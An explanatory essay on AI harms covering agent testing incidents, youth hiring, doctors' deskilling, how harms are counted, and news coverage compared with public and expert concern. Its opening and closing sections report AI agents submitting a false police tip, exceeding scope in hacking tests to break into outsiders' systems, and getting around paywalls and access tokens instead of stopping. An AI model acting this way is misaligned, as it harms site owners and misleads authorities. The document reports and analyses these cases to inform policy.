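On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

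More capable models have been involved in more serious incidents. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases.

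The people affected when companies test AI agents on live websites never agreed to take part. Lawmakers could decide how soon a company must notify them and whether to allow such tests at all.

### Hiring and lost skills

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment is about young people in white-collar jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

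The economists adjusted for what was happening at each company, so a general slump at some employers can't explain the result. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic may still have hit junior programmers especially hard. Anthropic's earlier research found only "tentative signs" of slower hiring of young Americans, as the company notes in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). A fall in junior hiring is compatible with Peter McCrory's finding of no material rise in unemployment, because young people in these occupations are a small part of the workforce.

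Surveys measure job losses less reliably than payroll records do. In an August survey that Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Dozens of friends can know about the same layoff, so the figure is a poor measure of how many jobs were lost. Anthropic surveyed Claude users, and a fifth voiced concern about losing work to AI. Those in the most exposed quarter of jobs mentioned it three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. These worries are consistent with the evidence on hiring but don't confirm it.

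Junior hiring is a public question because companies that each save money by hiring fewer beginners can together cause a shortage of experienced staff. One firm can cut its costs now and recruit experienced people from its competitors later, but if every firm does this, too few beginners will be trained to replace them.

AI can also weaken the skills of people who keep their jobs. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have caused part of the drop.

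### How do people count AI harms?

Nobody has a complete count of AI harms, because every method leaves some out.

| Method | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Collecting public reports of many kinds of harm | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |
| Court cases | Forcing companies to disclose evidence | People who don't know AI was involved, can't afford to sue or settle privately |
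| Audits | Measuring error rates under known conditions | Whether anyone acted on the errors, and systems that outsiders can't test |
| Company reports | Using records that nobody else can see | Other companies' products, and cases the company didn't find or chose not to publish |

Incident databases rely heavily on the news. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 2,724 articles and other reports about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about five per incident. An automated benefit decision that no newspaper covers is unlikely to appear in these databases.

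Lawsuits can show how widely a system is used before anyone knows whether it did harm. Derek Mobley, who was turned down for more than 100 jobs, accuses the software company Workday of screening out older applicants, among others. Workday denies it. In May 2025, a federal judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had said in a filing that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question.

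The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. It found a fourth while preparing transcripts for METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The count rose by a third because of better searching, although Claude had done nothing new. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as serious, which gives some reason to think the count is now nearly complete for incidents of that severity in the records it searched.

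Even a thorough company sees only part of most misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers often combine several platforms and sometimes several AI models. Publishing incidents can also hurt a company's reputation, while a competitor that never looks for misuse has no incidents to publish.

A rising count of reported incidents is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. More harm and more interest from reporters probably both contributed to the rise. If AI caused 1,000 harms in each of two years, and reporters found 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the count would double while the harm stayed the same. The count can also rise because more people use AI. If use and harm both doubled, each use would be no riskier than before.

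Definitions can change a count even more than attention does. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, and CyberScoop describes follow-up tests of two models in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The failure rates from these and the two tests already described span almost the whole possible range.

| Test of election answers, 2026 | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
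|---|---|---|
| Follow-up tests in three states | An error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (English) | Wrong, outdated or incomplete information | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

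The tests also used different chatbots and questions, so the definitions don't explain all of the variation. But Forum AI's two figures describe the same answers. In the follow-up tests with no errors, ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time.

### Which harms do journalists cover?

Allaham and colleagues also compared which AI risks the news covers in different countries. They gathered freely available English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

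| Category | Largest share of a country's articles | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | South Africa, 44.6% | Israel, 25.1% |
| Malicious use | Australia, 38.6% | United States, 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |
| Misinformation | Australia, 21.9% | Israel, 15.4% |

Journalists gave moderate attention to failures of AI systems themselves, including dangerous capabilities, with a high of 21.4% in Israel. They wrote less about privacy, the only category in which the countries did not clearly differ. They wrote least about human-computer interaction, the researchers' term for overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions. This category appeared in 9.3% of articles.

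The American articles differed by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets covered social and economic harm least (25.7%, against 36.7% for left-wing outlets) and discrimination most (36.1% against 24.9%), but the two sides differed on who the victims of discrimination were. Right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives and of images showing America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her for carjacking after a face recognition match.

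Outlets on both sides also worried about malicious use, but right-wing outlets feared that the government would make AI "woke", while left-wing outlets feared that AI would spread extremist content. A politician who proposed a law against "biased AI" might therefore win support from both sides for opposite reasons, then lose one side's support after explaining what the law would do.

The study has several weaknesses. Nearly two-thirds of the articles came from the United States, and only about 460 of those came from right-wing outlets. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. GPT-4o sorted most harms much as the human researchers did, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. It did worst on human-computer interaction, scoring 0.76. Mistakes on that scale might change the 9.3% somewhat, but they probably don't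 explain why the category ranked so far below the top ones.

### Do the public and specialists worry about the same harms?

Pew's 2024 survey asked about several similar harms, which allows a rough comparison with news coverage from the same period. Here "highly concerned" means "extremely" or "very" concerned.

| Harm | US articles reporting AI harm | US adults highly concerned | AI experts highly concerned |
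|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses (news: all social, economic and environmental harm) | 37% | 56% | 25% |
| Inaccurate information | 20% | 66% | 70% |
| Bias | 20% | 55% | 55% |
| Less human connection (news: overreliance and loss of control) | 9% (all six countries) | 57% | 37% |

Experts and the public agreed about inaccurate information and bias, and each topic got roughly half as much coverage as social and economic harm. Experts and the public disagreed most about jobs, and the public has remained pessimistic. In October 2026, according to Berkowitz, Americans who doubted that AI would create jobs outnumbered those who expected it to by about 30 percentage points.

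By this comparison, dependence on AI is the most neglected subject. More than half of Americans in the Public Record survey worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, but the news category that covers this fear came last in all six countries. People must have got this worry mostly from outside the news, perhaps from their own experience or their children's homework.

Academic specialists have different priorities again. Allaham and colleagues compared the news with the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 56 published lists of AI risks, and concluded that researchers focus more on failures of AI systems and journalists more on tangible effects on society. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in the academic lists, although 46% of them included it, compared with about a fifth of the news articles. Lists of risks are supposed to be complete, unlike news stories, so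 only the rankings are worth comparing.

### Why do these harms get so little attention?

Applied harms often lack the features that make something news. Reporters can cover one company laying off 5,000 people, but there is no single event to cover when 5,000 companies each hire one fewer graduate. Researchers could see the Polish doctors' loss of skill only by comparing many patients over months.

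The people affected also seldom get to explain what happened. In Zai and colleagues' study of eight newspapers, only about 9% of the interpretations of AI came from anyone other than journalists, businesspeople, scientists and politicians, and that 9% included workers, campaigners and people whom AI had harmed. Someone wrongly flagged for benefit fraud has no press office and may not want to be named in a newspaper story about fraud.

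Expert discussion overlooks different harms, because benchmarks test models rather than the organisations that use them. A model can pass a test for bias and still do damage in an agency where busy staff never question its scores. Researchers need the agency's cooperation to study how its staff use the model, and an agency with a high error rate has little reason to cooperate.

These obstacles can be overcome. Journalists helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and found racial disparities in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. In both cases, they had documents or data covering many people, which let them show that scattered complaints were part of a pattern.

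### Do present and future risks compete?

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about extinction did not make people care less about present harms. Some harms also belong to both the debate about extinction and the debate about present harms. Anthropic found that in most recent cases where Claude did something unintended, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task. In some of these cases, Claude reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

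The website's owner would see this as an ordinary present harm, similar to trespassing, while a safety researcher would see it as a warning, because a model that tries to get around restrictions could do far worse with better skills and more access. The attack on Hugging Face shows what that can look like. Both would want the company to keep records of what its agents do, limit their internet access and retrain a model that misbehaves.

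People would probably disagree about how serious each case is. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, and the false tip in Philadelphia apparently caused no harm beyond the time police spent checking it. Someone who counts only damage would rank the tip among the least serious cases, while someone looking for early signs of a dangerous tendency would rank it higher, because Claude gave police false information without anyone asking it to.

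Other applied harms overlap less with future risks. Monitoring that catches a propagandist may also catch someone planning a biological attack, but better containment of AI agents won't help a graduate find a job or a tenant appeal a benefit decision. These harms do compete with future risks for officials' time and money. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline falls outside that definition, so legislators who want to prevent it need a different law.
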